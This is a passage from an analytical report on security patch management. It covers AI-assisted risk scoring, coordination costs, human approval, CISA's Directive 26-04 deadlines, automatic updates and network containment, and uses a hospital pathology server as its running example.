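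For other products, the software maker could score its own patches and publish the results. A company that manages patches for thousands of customers could also pool their experience, so that a hospital would know within hours whether a patch had broken similar servers elsewhere. Meta is working on a model that predicts which changes to settings will cause incidents, which is closer to the hospital's problem. In 2025, however, it described that work as less advanced than its scoring of code.

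### How much cheaper could coordination get?

Even after patches were scored, people would still have to agree on when to install them. Economists use the term *transaction costs* for the effort of finding partners, negotiating terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do most of this work at very low cost. Because an agent costs little to run, it can conduct many negotiations at once and begin them long in advance. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027. A hospital's agent could similarly contact the owners of every affected system on the same morning, or book next year's maintenance windows before anyone knows which patches will need them.

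The chapter is about markets, so applying it to approval inside a hospital is an extension. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do better where people's preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer cares about dozens of things and may struggle to list them all. On this view, agents should be ready to schedule patches before they are ready to approve them. Choosing an hour when the laboratory can manage without its server is more like selling a house, while deciding whether a patch might corrupt test results is more like buying one.

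Making change requests easier to write can also overload the people who review them. When AI makes it easy to write job applications, employers receive too many and find it harder to pick the right candidate. A change advisory board could have the same trouble with well-written change requests, much as Meta's reviewers did with AI-written code. If agents submit five times as many requests and the board still reads every one, approval will take longer.

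### The gain depends on the steps around it

Making one step faster may achieve little if the steps that depend on it stay the same. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) analyzes this with a mathematical model of an organization that makes two related decisions. The paper's examples come from retail, but the model fits a hospital well.

Suppose a hospital's security team chooses when to install each patch, and the laboratory arranges its staff around the downtime. The team has always used the same day each month, which is the best choice 60% of the time, and the laboratory plans for that day. Then the hospital buys an AI tool that always identifies the best day. If the team follows the tool without telling the laboratory, it will always choose the best day, but the laboratory will be unprepared 40% of the time.

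The tool's value depends on how closely the two decisions are linked. Suppose that in a loosely linked organization, a good date adds 5 points and a prepared laboratory adds 3, each regardless of the other. In a tightly linked organization, the hospital gains 10 points if both go right and nothing otherwise. Telling the laboratory about a changed date subtracts 1 point each time.

| | Fixed date, no AI | AI picks the date | AI picks the date and the laboratory is told |
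|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely linked | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Tightly linked | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.6 |

In the loosely linked case without AI, the good date comes up 60% of the time and the laboratory is always ready, so the average is 0.6 × 5 + 3 = 6. With AI but no message, the average is 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.8. The tool would lower the average if a prepared laboratory were worth more than a good date. In the tightly linked case, both decisions go right 60% of the time with or without the tool, so AI alone adds nothing. Once the laboratory hears about each new date, the tool adds 3.6 points, the largest gain in the table.

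A hospital that can't read its test results while a server restarts is tightly linked. The model therefore supports using AI for coordination, since the hospital gains nothing unless the message reaches the laboratory. It also suggests that a hospital could buy a very good risk-scoring tool and see no benefit. If the tool scores a patch in one minute but the board still considers the patch at its next monthly meeting, the hospital installs it on the same day as before.

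Two later papers reach related conclusions. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so organizations may have to automate several at once. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that AI is worth more when it can do neighboring steps in an unbroken chain. They also find that a firm may do best to give AI a step in the middle of a chain even if people perform that step better. A hospital that automates testing and rollout will therefore be under pressure to automate the approval step between them, even if its staff have better judgment.

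These are theories, and there is little evidence yet on how organizations adapt. The economist David Autor asks in lecture slides from March 2026 whether adopting AI requires organizational change, and writes that "we know almost nothing about this so far". History suggests that such change can be slow. AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators with automatic switchboards because nearly every other part of the business depended on how operators handled calls, according to AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*.

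The model of Agrawal and colleagues also assumes that both decision-makers want what is best for the organization as a whole. In a real hospital, the laboratory manager may refuse a date that suits everyone else, especially if they will have to answer for any lost results. AI agents can make sure the manager knows about the patch, has seen the test results and has convenient times to choose from, but the manager can still say no.

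## The case that institutions must decide for themselves

Whoever approves a patch has to predict its likely effects and then commit the organization to living with them. AI can do much of the prediction, but the commitment is an act of authority, more like signing a contract than solving a problem. A laboratory manager may understand a patch well and still refuse the maintenance window to install it. Better analysis would therefore only partly shorten the wait for approval.

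People give four reasons for keeping a human in charge of approval: someone must answer for an outage, the necessary knowledge is local and unrecorded, the parties want different things, and a law or contract may require a named person or a certified configuration. AI weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

### Where practitioners kept people in the process

Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, interviewed 17 people who patched systems for an Australian state health agency and worked for either the agency or one of two IT contractors. One contractor's team managed 1,800 servers. Software patched about 1,200 (67%) automatically. Engineers logged in to watch the installation on another 200 (11%) because something had gone wrong with the automatic process. The team patched the other 400 (22%)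 by hand because patching them depended on decisions that were very hard or impossible to automate. One manager described telling a client that a system had to restart, and said the client might refuse because four missions were under way.

The interviewees wanted people involved when plans changed suddenly, when a decision depended on knowing the local systems, when the software was old, and when colleagues needed persuading. A manager of medical-record systems called coordination "a purely human-driven process" and could not see how AI would help find an outage window.

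That judgment is dated, because the interviews took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and much of the manual work they describe has little to do with authority. Every month, the contractor's patching lead exported the details of 1,800 servers into a spreadsheet with 27 columns and searched it for free patching windows. Some staff resisted scheduling software because they were used to Excel, but many others wanted a single screen that showed every patch schedule and sent changes straight to the patching tool. An AI agent could now do most of this work, but it could not overrule the client that had four missions under way.

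### Someone has to answer for an outage

Failed patches take a lot of work to undo. One contractor's delivery lead recalled months when the team had to roll back 20, 30 or 40 servers. Somebody also has to explain these failures to staff on the wards. Nobody can discipline or dismiss a language model, so the blame for its mistakes falls on whoever let it act.

Fear of blame can also make an approver more cautious about patching than the hospital wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch has a 2% chance of taking the laboratory's server down for one day. Waiting two weeks carries a 1% chance of a break-in that would take it down for 20 days. The laboratory manager gets all the blame for a failed patch but only 5% of the blame for a break-in, because most of that blame falls on the security team.

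| | Expected days lost by patching now | Expected days lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| The manager's share | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The manager's share, if AI testing prevents 90% of failures | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| The manager's share, if they take 20% of the blame for a break-in | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The hospital should patch at once, but the manager benefits from waiting. Better testing can change the manager's decision by reducing what they could be blamed for. Holding the manager responsible for more of the damage from a late patch can do the same without AI.

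The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026) takes the second approach. Staff who do not install a patch must report this to the system's risk owner, who remains responsible for the resulting exposure. If the department decides to leave a flaw unfixed, a named person must explicitly accept the remaining risk.

People with authority can evidently decide quickly when they treat a matter as urgent, so the need for a signature does not explain why getting one takes weeks. The health teams in the interview study had to install emergency patches within 48 hours of release, and people planned those installations. The teams could not work at that pace for every patch.

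### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A good inventory would show which systems depend on one another. One analyst at the health agency said the best they had was a server list that might not be accurate and didn't show how the servers were connected. Another interviewee said that when an old system breaks, the team finds someone who knows it, gets it working again, "and then we don't touch it".

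Suppliers' notes do not always show what a patch might break. One Windows security patch stopped newer desktops from printing through Windows 2003 systems, but nothing in its description indicated that it changed how the machines communicated. Only someone who knew the organization still relied on those old systems could have guessed that printing was at risk.

Staff members' knowledge of a system is a strong reason to consult them but a weak reason to give them a permanent veto, because an AI agent can use that knowledge once it is recorded. The agent could also help build the record by observing which servers exchange data, reading old fault reports, and asking staff about anything it can't explain.

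Attackers can use local knowledge too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that Claude Mythos Preview was weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems, and got stuck on a simulated industrial network in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the Alliance warns that the model may succeed on such systems for anyone who supplies the missing expertise, which should worry organizations with unusual or poorly documented infrastructure. Defenders also need that expertise, because a model can't account for an undocumented print server unless it has a way to discover it. Records also go out of date, and an agent that relies on an old one may confidently give bad advice.

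### People who want different things

A security team that wants a patch installed and a ward that wants its server running may agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Dissanayake and colleagues heard of teams that neglected security patches, senior managers who delayed approval, and other parties who refused to cooperate. In those cases, someone had to explain why the patch mattered and negotiate a date. A separate study of 132 delayed patching tasks by Dissanayake and colleagues found that coordination was the most prominent cause of delay.

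Better analysis settles some of these disputes. If the ward expects a two-hour interruption and tests show ten minutes, it may drop its objection. A scheduling agent might also find an hour on Sunday morning when nobody needs the system. But a server that supports an emergency department around the clock has no free hour. Patching it on any date disrupts the department for the benefit of the whole hospital, and only someone with authority over both sides can insist on a date.

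Giving each side its own AI agent would not remove the conflict. The ward's agent would argue for the ward, and the security team's agent would stress the danger of waiting. Both cases would be better argued, but an executive would still have to choose between them.

Technical work can sometimes remove the conflict. The agency's change manager wished for patches that needed no restart, because then "it wouldn't matter when you patch as much". Running an application on two servers has a similar effect, since one can keep working while the other restarts. If the ward loses nothing, it has no reason to refuse the patch. But some of the agency's applications could not run on two servers, so each patch to them still meant an interruption.

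### Rules that require a person or a fixed configuration

If a contract requires a named person to approve each change, even a perfect risk estimate cannot replace that approval. Expel, which sells security services, describes it as an unsolved problem that compliance rules require human involvement while AI produces code ten times as fast. Unlike a ward's need for its server, however, these rules can be changed by the people who wrote them.

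The Department for Work and Pensions did so in June 2026. Its standard now allows software to respond to security threats at four levels of authority:

- **Inform:** the software notifies staff.
- **Remind:** it prompts them about a deadline.
- **Warn:** it proposes an action and waits for approval.
- **Respond:** it carries out an action that staff approved in advance.

The software must refer the decision to an accountable person if the risk exceeds its delegated authority or its confidence is low. Better analysis would mean fewer low-confidence cases, but a person would still decide high-stakes cases however confident the software was.

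#### Medical devices

A manufacturer sells an infusion pump or a scanner as a tested combination of hardware and software. A hospital that installs an operating-system patch before the manufacturer has tested it can't be sure that the pump still gives the right dose, and may lose the manufacturer's support. Even if the hospital's own approval board is willing to act the same day, it may have to wait for the manufacturer to decide. AI could help the manufacturer test sooner, but the manufacturer would still have to take responsibility for the result.

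#### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems open valves, run turbines and switch electrical equipment. Some plants run for months between planned stops, and a badly timed restart can halt production or put workers in danger. If a failed patch injures someone, restoring the old software does not reverse the harm. Patches are also harder to test than in an office, because a realistic test system must include the machinery or a good simulation of it.

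Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly distinguishes phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch, from things like cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems. According to the essay, owners will not patch all of these systems fast enough, so there may be a few years of constant hacks before defenders eventually gain the advantage.

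#### Software with no supported fix

Some software is so old that its maker no longer issues patches. The health teams aimed to patch 99% of their servers and usually never patched the rest, partly because of such systems. Replacing these systems is expensive and may interrupt an important service, so organizations keep them running.

The hospital can now use AI to write a fix without the supplier. But it would then have more to approve, because it would be running clinical software with code that no supplier supports. Otherwise, it can isolate the system, replace it, or accept the risk.

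The Department for Work and Pensions allows seven days to patch a critical flaw in an older system and five days in a modern one. For the least serious flaws, it allows 45 days and 30 days respectively. It also requires stricter access controls on anything that communicates with older systems. If a risk owner accepts a flaw, the department reviews the decision every three months and cancels it immediately if attackers start using the flaw. AI could shorten the time it takes to notice such attacks, and a person would then have to decide again in less time.

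### Why the remaining delays may be slow to disappear

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for arguing that AI will spread through society gradually. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back because earlier technology had already made them efficient. They say the real bottlenecks are hard to speed up because of regulation and other outside constraints. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of failing to modernize are plain.

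The guide does not discuss patching, but the 1,800 servers fit the pattern. Ordinary software had automated two-thirds of the installations before modern AI. The remaining third included those that needed someone's decision.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, separates the invention of a capability from its use in products, early adoption, and the later adaptation of organizations. A hospital could buy a scheduling agent in a month, and its staff could learn to use it within a few more. Changing who may order a restart is part of the last stage and needs agreement from the wards, the managers, and perhaps an insurer or regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor think more capable AI will not remove these barriers by itself, and that some limits on AI systems should stay.

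Others expect capable AI to overcome the barriers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes their argument that very capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own adoption, while competition would push organizations to use them. The argument is most persuasive for local knowledge, which an AI agent could gather by working in a hospital for a few months. It is less persuasive for conflicts of interest, because even an agent that understood a ward perfectly would need someone's permission to interrupt the ward's work.

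Attackers may pressure institutions to change, as competition does elsewhere. Organizations with weak security have often been able to underinvest in defense without being punished for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will expose them to more attackers more often, and will let those attackers strike sooner. Catching up with today's best defenders would then not be enough. It may be accurate to predict that hospitals will change slowly, but that doesn't make slow change safe.

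### Amazon and the extra signature

Faster technical work can also create more approval work. News reports in March 2026 suggested this had happened at Amazon, though the company disputes the main claims.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one six-hour failure that blocked checkout, account access and prices for millions of customers. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference to AI was deleted before a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times also linked Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, to an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the previous December.

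According to a briefing note quoted in the newspaper article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon published a correction on its website.

| Question | Press accounts of internal documents and events | Amazon's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the retail outages? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a series of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
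| Did AI-assisted changes need senior approval? | Yes, for junior and mid-level engineers | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements |
| What caused the December interruption? | It followed changes that engineers let Kiro make | Someone had set access permissions wrongly, which could happen with any tool |

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the full documents, but Amazon accepts that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The incident shows that relying on old records is dangerous even in a company with far more engineers than any hospital.

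Amazon also said its systems had let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have. If so, limiting how far any change can spread would help more than requiring a senior engineer's approval. Amazon described the December interruption as affecting one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, but even by that account, the failure concerned what an engineer or tool had permission to do. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* suggests that the company tightened some controls, whether or not it added a rule about AI.

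If a company did require the extra signature, its senior staff would fall behind on reviews as AI increased the number of changes. If one senior engineer can review 40 changes a week and AI doubles the team's output from 40 to 80, the backlog grows by 40 changes every week. Meta's figures on its overloaded reviewers are better evidence of this problem than the disputed events at Amazon.

### How the boundary has moved before

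Institutions already let software make many changes without approving each one. Browsers update themselves on millions of office computers, and the contractor has 1,200 servers that are patched automatically. The health teams lacked the resources to test patches for desktop computers, so they skipped testing. They patched 10% of the machines first, then 30%, then the remaining 60%.

In each case, someone with authority approved a whole class of changes in advance, as happens with pre-approved changes in formal change management. That answers much of the argument from accountability, since a named person can take responsibility for the rule instead of for every patch. It can also help with conflicts of interest, because the ward and the security team can negotiate once about which hours and kinds of patch are acceptable, before either knows which patch will be inconvenient.

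The revision history of the Department for Work and Pensions' standard is a rare record of this boundary moving. The department published the first version in December 2019, amended it in August 2020 to cover automated patching, and gave automation more emphasis in January 2021. In July 2024 it changed "should" to "must" in the clause that now requires automated patching wherever possible. The 2026 version added automated responses, and the department cited the growth of AI-driven threats as a reason for the update. The change took six and a half years, and a written standard does not prove that staff follow it.

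Delegation was acceptable partly because of the threat and partly because the damage from a mistake was limited. The department requires a health check on the service after an automatic action, and the software must reverse the change if the service has badly deteriorated. Meta's daily cap on AI-written changes gives similar protection. Low stakes also helped in the health teams' desktop rollout, where a fault in the first wave would affect only a tenth of the machines.

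These conditions are hardest to meet on the systems where approval takes longest. A desktop computer is easy to restore and its user can borrow another, while a turbine controller or an old clinical server may have no substitute. Hospitals can still meet the conditions for some servers by paying for a second server that takes over during restarts and testing that the switch works. The ward can then approve automatic patching once instead of being asked every month.

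## The case for fixed rules, automatic updates and containment

Fixed rules, automatic updates and containment are all meant to reduce the number of decisions patching requires. If AI helps software makers publish fifty fixes a month instead of ten, a hospital that approves every fix has five times as many decisions to make, while one that has already agreed on a rule may have no more than before. This benefit doesn't depend on how good AI becomes at testing or scheduling, so organizations without AI tools can get it too.

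### Deadlines that depend on four questions

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix each flaw. One reason, according to CISA (2026), is that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

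- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system, rather than giving partial control?

| Questions answered "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
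| Automation and total control only | 60 days |
| Any other two | 14 days |
| KEV catalog only | 14 days |
| Exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next major upgrade |

If a flaw has a three-day deadline, is in the KEV catalog and gives attackers total control, the agency must also check whether they have already broken in.

The rule leaves agencies little to argue about. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes its assessments of exploitation, automation and attacker control for every flaw with a CVE number, so each agency has to judge only whether its own system is exposed.

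Suppose the pathology server belongs to a federal hospital, and outside doctors look up results on it over the internet. A researcher publishes a flaw that lets attackers take total control automatically, but nobody has seen an attack yet.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Outside doctors can reach the server | 3 days |
| The hospital takes the server off the internet | 60 days |
| CISA then adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |

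Taking the server off the internet gives the hospital another 57 days while there are no known attacks, but no extra time once the flaw is in the catalog.

CISA was already setting short deadlines for exploited flaws in the autumn. In late October, attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that could give them control of a web server without a password. As of Tuesday, 27 October, federal agencies had until that Thursday to fix them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). By contrast, ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a 2015 flaw that helps only attackers who are already on the machine. When CISA added it to its catalog of exploited flaws in August, agencies got two weeks to fix it.

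The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. Waiting for CISA to list a flaw can delay patching even when a fix is available. The makers of Node.js, which runs many web applications, released a fix for a serious flaw on 21 October. CISA later confirmed attacks and ordered agencies to patch by 10 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*. An agency that waited for that order and then met the deadline could have run the flawed version for 20 days after the fix came out.

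### What the 2021 deadlines achieved

The new directive replaces one from November 2021, which created the KEV catalog and set agencies a deadline for fixing each listed flaw, whether or not the affected system was exposed. ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* reports that agencies at first had two weeks for recent flaws and about six months for those from before 2021. From spring 2022, CISA usually allowed three weeks.

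CISA's own figures suggest that the deadlines helped. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of catalog flaws that federal agencies left open for 45 days or more fell by 72%. But the same share also fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service, even though the directive didn't apply to them. Some of the federal improvement would therefore probably have happened without the deadlines, perhaps because anyone could see from the catalog which flaws attackers were using.

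The best outside evidence comes from Bitsight, which rates organizations' security by scanning them from the internet. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's data on more than a million organizations and about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organizations to fix a flaw by CISA's deadline, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organizations.

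Bitsight observed the systems directly, so better reporting by agencies cannot explain this gap. However, agencies may have differed from the other organizations in ways other than being subject to the directive. For example, Edwards found that organizations with more employees patched faster, and many federal agencies are large. Bitsight also sees few systems inside an organization's network, so the agencies could have patched exposed servers quickly and neglected the rest.

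Another of Edwards' results is more dramatic but is weaker evidence about the effect of deadlines. Organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalog and 621 days to fix others. But nearly 60% of the catalog flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organizations took about the same time to fix medium-severity flaws whether or not they were in the catalog. Most of these organizations were also free to ignore CISA's dates. They may have hurried because they learned that attackers were using a serious flaw.

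Agencies missed the binding one-week deadline for almost half of the critical flaws. Deadlines seem to have sped up patching, but not nearly enough for agencies to meet them reliably.

### Making delay the choice that needs an owner

A deadline doesn't help much if the patch still needs approval from someone who doesn't respond. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses this by telling organizations to update by default. Qualys, which sells scanning software, lists this as the first of the NCSC's five principles. Another is that the organization must own the risk of not updating. Vicarius, which sells patching software, explains that senior staff should make any decision not to update. The NCSC's guidance allowed between 5 and 14 days for updates, according to Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024).

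An update-by-default policy mainly changes what happens when no one responds. When the Australian health agency recorded "no response from the business", the patch was delayed. Under an update-by-default policy, the team would have installed it on the planned date unless someone objected.

Letting patches go ahead by default matters more as the number of people involved grows. Suppose a patch affects five system owners who act independently, and each has an 80% chance of answering within a week. If all five must approve, the chance of having every answer in time is only 33%, even if nobody objects. If the patch goes ahead unless someone objects, and each owner has a 5% chance of objecting, it goes ahead on time 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a default can remove a delay without changing anyone's opinion of the patch.

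Objecting to a patch also has to take some effort, or cautious managers will do it every month. The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* requires a written request for an exception, with the reason, the risk to the department, the difficulties in patching and a review date. The team that handles these requests should also try to get confirmation from the senior official responsible for the service. Under a similar rule, a laboratory manager who could once delay a patch by ignoring an email would have to give a written reason under their own name.

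Updating by default is riskier when no one objects only because nobody was paying attention. An owner on holiday, for example, can't warn the team that an old printer system depends on the server. The default therefore suits systems that staff can restore quickly. For other systems, a hospital would need a named deputy to respond when the owner is away.

### Updates that skip the customer's approval

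Software makers can remove the decision to patch by installing updates themselves, as browser makers already do. With a cloud service, the supplier runs the software on its own machines, so one team can patch it for every customer. In the PaperCut campaign, each of the 395 compromised organizations was responsible for its own server. A single supplier running all those servers could have patched them in one operation, though a break-in at that supplier might have exposed every customer.

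*Hot patching* changes a program's code while it is running, without a restart, so the pathology laboratory would not have to plan for an interruption. Microsoft turned this on by default in May 2026 for eligible Windows devices that organizations manage through its Intune service, according to a security alert on the NHS Digital website. The NCSC recommends automatic hot patching wherever suppliers offer it. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects AI to cause a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly found flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*.

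If the supplier installs a bad update, the customer bears most of the loss. The supplier can withdraw the update, but the laboratory has to manage without its results in the meantime, and software contracts usually limit what the supplier must pay. Automatic updates can also fail on many computers at once, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Hospitals that patch on different days can learn from one another's failures. A supplier can get some of the same protection by updating its customers in stages.

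Moving the decision to the supplier changes who gets the blame. The laboratory manager in the earlier example preferred to wait because they would be blamed for a failed patch. If the supplier installed the patch, nobody could blame the manager for approving it. The supplier has reason to avoid both broken updates and unpatched flaws, since customers will hold it responsible for either.

However, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns in *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches* (2021) that some suppliers combine security fixes with new features in automatic updates, which can disrupt how an organization works. A hospital might trust a supplier to fix a flaw overnight but not to rearrange the screen on which staff read test results. Suppliers that want customers to accept automatic updates could ship security fixes separately.

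### Containing an attack before the patch

Patching rules don't help until a patch exists. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list on or before the day the flaws were published. Containment can help against those attacks because it limits what an intruder can reach or do while the flaw remains.

The simplest method is to take a system off the public internet. An attacker then has to get into the organization's network by some other route before using the flaw. *Network segmentation* makes it harder for an intruder to move between machines by dividing the network so that each machine can reach only the ones it needs. If the pathology server can communicate only with the test equipment and the patient-record system, an intruder who controls it can't go directly to the payroll server.

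A narrower measure is a *blocking rule*, which tells a firewall or similar filter to reject traffic that looks like a particular attack. The Node.js flaw was in code that unpacks data compressed in the Brotli format, and malformed data could crash a server or let an attacker run code on it. An organization could have set a filter to reject Brotli-compressed requests until it had patched. But the filter would also have rejected legitimate requests in that format, and might have missed malformed data inside an uploaded file.

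All of these measures need coordination. Somebody who knows the application has to say whether a blocking rule will break it. Doctors who check results from home have to agree to lose access or to connect through a private network. Segmentation needs the most preparation because staff have to learn which machines depend on one another, and the Australian health agency's server list didn't show that. A wrong guess about those dependencies can cut a working connection, as a bad patch can.

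The advantage of segmentation is that an organization does most of the coordination once. A hospital that separates its pathology server from its payroll system this year has some protection against any flaw found in either system next year. A late patch also puts less at risk, so the hospital has more time to test it properly. Blocking rules take more repeated work, since each new attack may need its own rule and its own discussion.

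US policy now gives organizations a reason to contain flaws early. As in the pathology example, removing a server from the internet can extend a federal deadline from 3 days to 60. FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, lets a provider reduce a danger without fully fixing the flaw, for example by making it unreachable from the internet. The provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't, so it can't gain time merely by claiming that an attack would be difficult.

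Containment is also an option for old systems that have no supported fix, though the NCSC would rather organizations replaced them. Whitehouse advises starting with internet-facing systems and working inward. That order makes sense for a hospital that can't segment its whole network before the patch wave arrives.

### Why some organizations saw no reason to hurry

All of these remedies existed before AI agents, but many organizations didn't use them. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the organizations that lag behind "trailing-edge". They rely on old software, have too few security staff and patch slowly. Some lag out of inertia, but others may have judged, reasonably at the time, that attackers would not bother with them.

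That judgment could have been right. Suppose a break-in at a small clinic earns an attacker $20,000, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each attempt is then worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $3,000 of a skilled person's time, the attacker will choose another target.

Suppose a break-in would cost the clinic $400,000 and faster patching would cost it $20,000 a year. If the chance of a break-in is 1% a year, the average annual loss is $4,000, so the clinic saves money by patching slowly.

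If AI agents reduce the cost of an attempt to $100, the clinic becomes worth attacking. If its yearly chance of a break-in rises to 10%, its average yearly loss becomes $40,000. Faster patching then pays for itself if it prevents more than half of the break-ins. The PaperCut campaign, whose victims included many schools and universities, fits this pattern.

Higher risk won't necessarily make the clinic act in time. It may not learn that its risk has risen until somebody attacks it or a neighbor. Some of the harm also falls on patients whose records leak, rather than on the clinic. Both are reasons for an outside authority to set a minimum standard.

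Directive 26-04 binds only federal civilian agencies, so it is not that standard for most trailing-edge organizations. CISA encourages everyone else to follow it, and Wiley Rein expects versions of it to appear in contracts with government suppliers. The firm calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule that every organization should follow. A clinic with one technician would probably gain more from automatic updates, which need hardly any staff, than from a three-day deadline.

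### Can a deadline work without more staff?

A deadline can speed up urgent fixes without adding remediation capacity if it lets other work wait, as Directive 26-04 is designed to do. When CISA analyzed one large agency, only 1% of flaw instances fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). CISA official Chris Butera hopes the directive "will not require additional work".

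Suppose an agency learns of 1,000 flaws every 60 days and has enough staff to fix 430 in that time. With CISA's proportions, about 600 can wait for an upgrade that will replace the software anyway. The agency has to fix the other 400 within 60 days at most, which it can just manage. But if AI-driven discovery doubles the number of flaws, it has to fix 800 with the same staff, and it will miss deadlines however well it sorts the work.

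There are other reasons to doubt Butera's hope. Checking for a break-in takes time. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends that a team decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether it needs to investigate, then collect evidence and patch within 24 hours, and finish its report within 72. The team has to save the contents of a machine's memory before patching, because switching the machine off would erase them. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* notes that agencies face this work after severe cuts to their budgets and staff, although CISA has offered to help with the analysis.

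Urgent deadlines may also be more common than the 1% suggests. Tod Beardsley, who helped write CISA's favorable account of the 2021 deadlines and used to run the KEV section there, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that he said on LinkedIn he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 75 catalog deadlines in the 60 days to 5 December 2026, more than one a day. Some allowed more than three days, and no agency runs all of the affected products, but every agency has to check whether it runs each one.

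An agency that can't patch on time may make its reports look better instead. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalize those that missed deadlines. The government's *FY22-23 Priority Goals* aimed for only half of agencies to meet the directive's automated reporting requirement by September 2023, almost two years after the directive took effect. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA uses to scan them from outside. The new directive requires agencies to remove those blocks immediately, which will make it harder for them to overstate their progress.

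Mit Patel, who runs a company that checks whether security measures work, thinks the number of days is the wrong thing to argue about. In comments published by longform.social, he says most agencies can't find every system they own or prove that a patch reached it. His company sells such proof, but the health agency's unreliable server list suggests the problem is real. An inventory kept up to date by AI would also make false reports easier to catch.

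Agencies don't have to follow the new timelines in full until 7 December 2026, so nobody can measure compliance yet. Bitsight's study of the 2021 deadlines suggests that the new timelines will change some behavior, even without penalties. Cloud providers have a stronger incentive to pay for more staff or better tools, because they could lose their federal customers. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that isn't following its matching rules after 7 March 2027. An agency that misses a deadline may have no money for more staff or better tools.

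## Where the time goes: measured patch delays

A patch can be late because people are waiting for one another, because there are too few people to do the work, or because the system can't accept the patch. An AI scheduling agent could shorten the wait for an answer, but it wouldn't restore a supplier's support for an old server.

The evidence is divided on which cause of delay matters most. A study of one health agency's task logs found mostly coordination problems. The telecom company Verizon and the scanning company Qualys, which analyzed about a billion records from thousands of organizations, blame the growing volume of work.

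### What held up the health agency's patches

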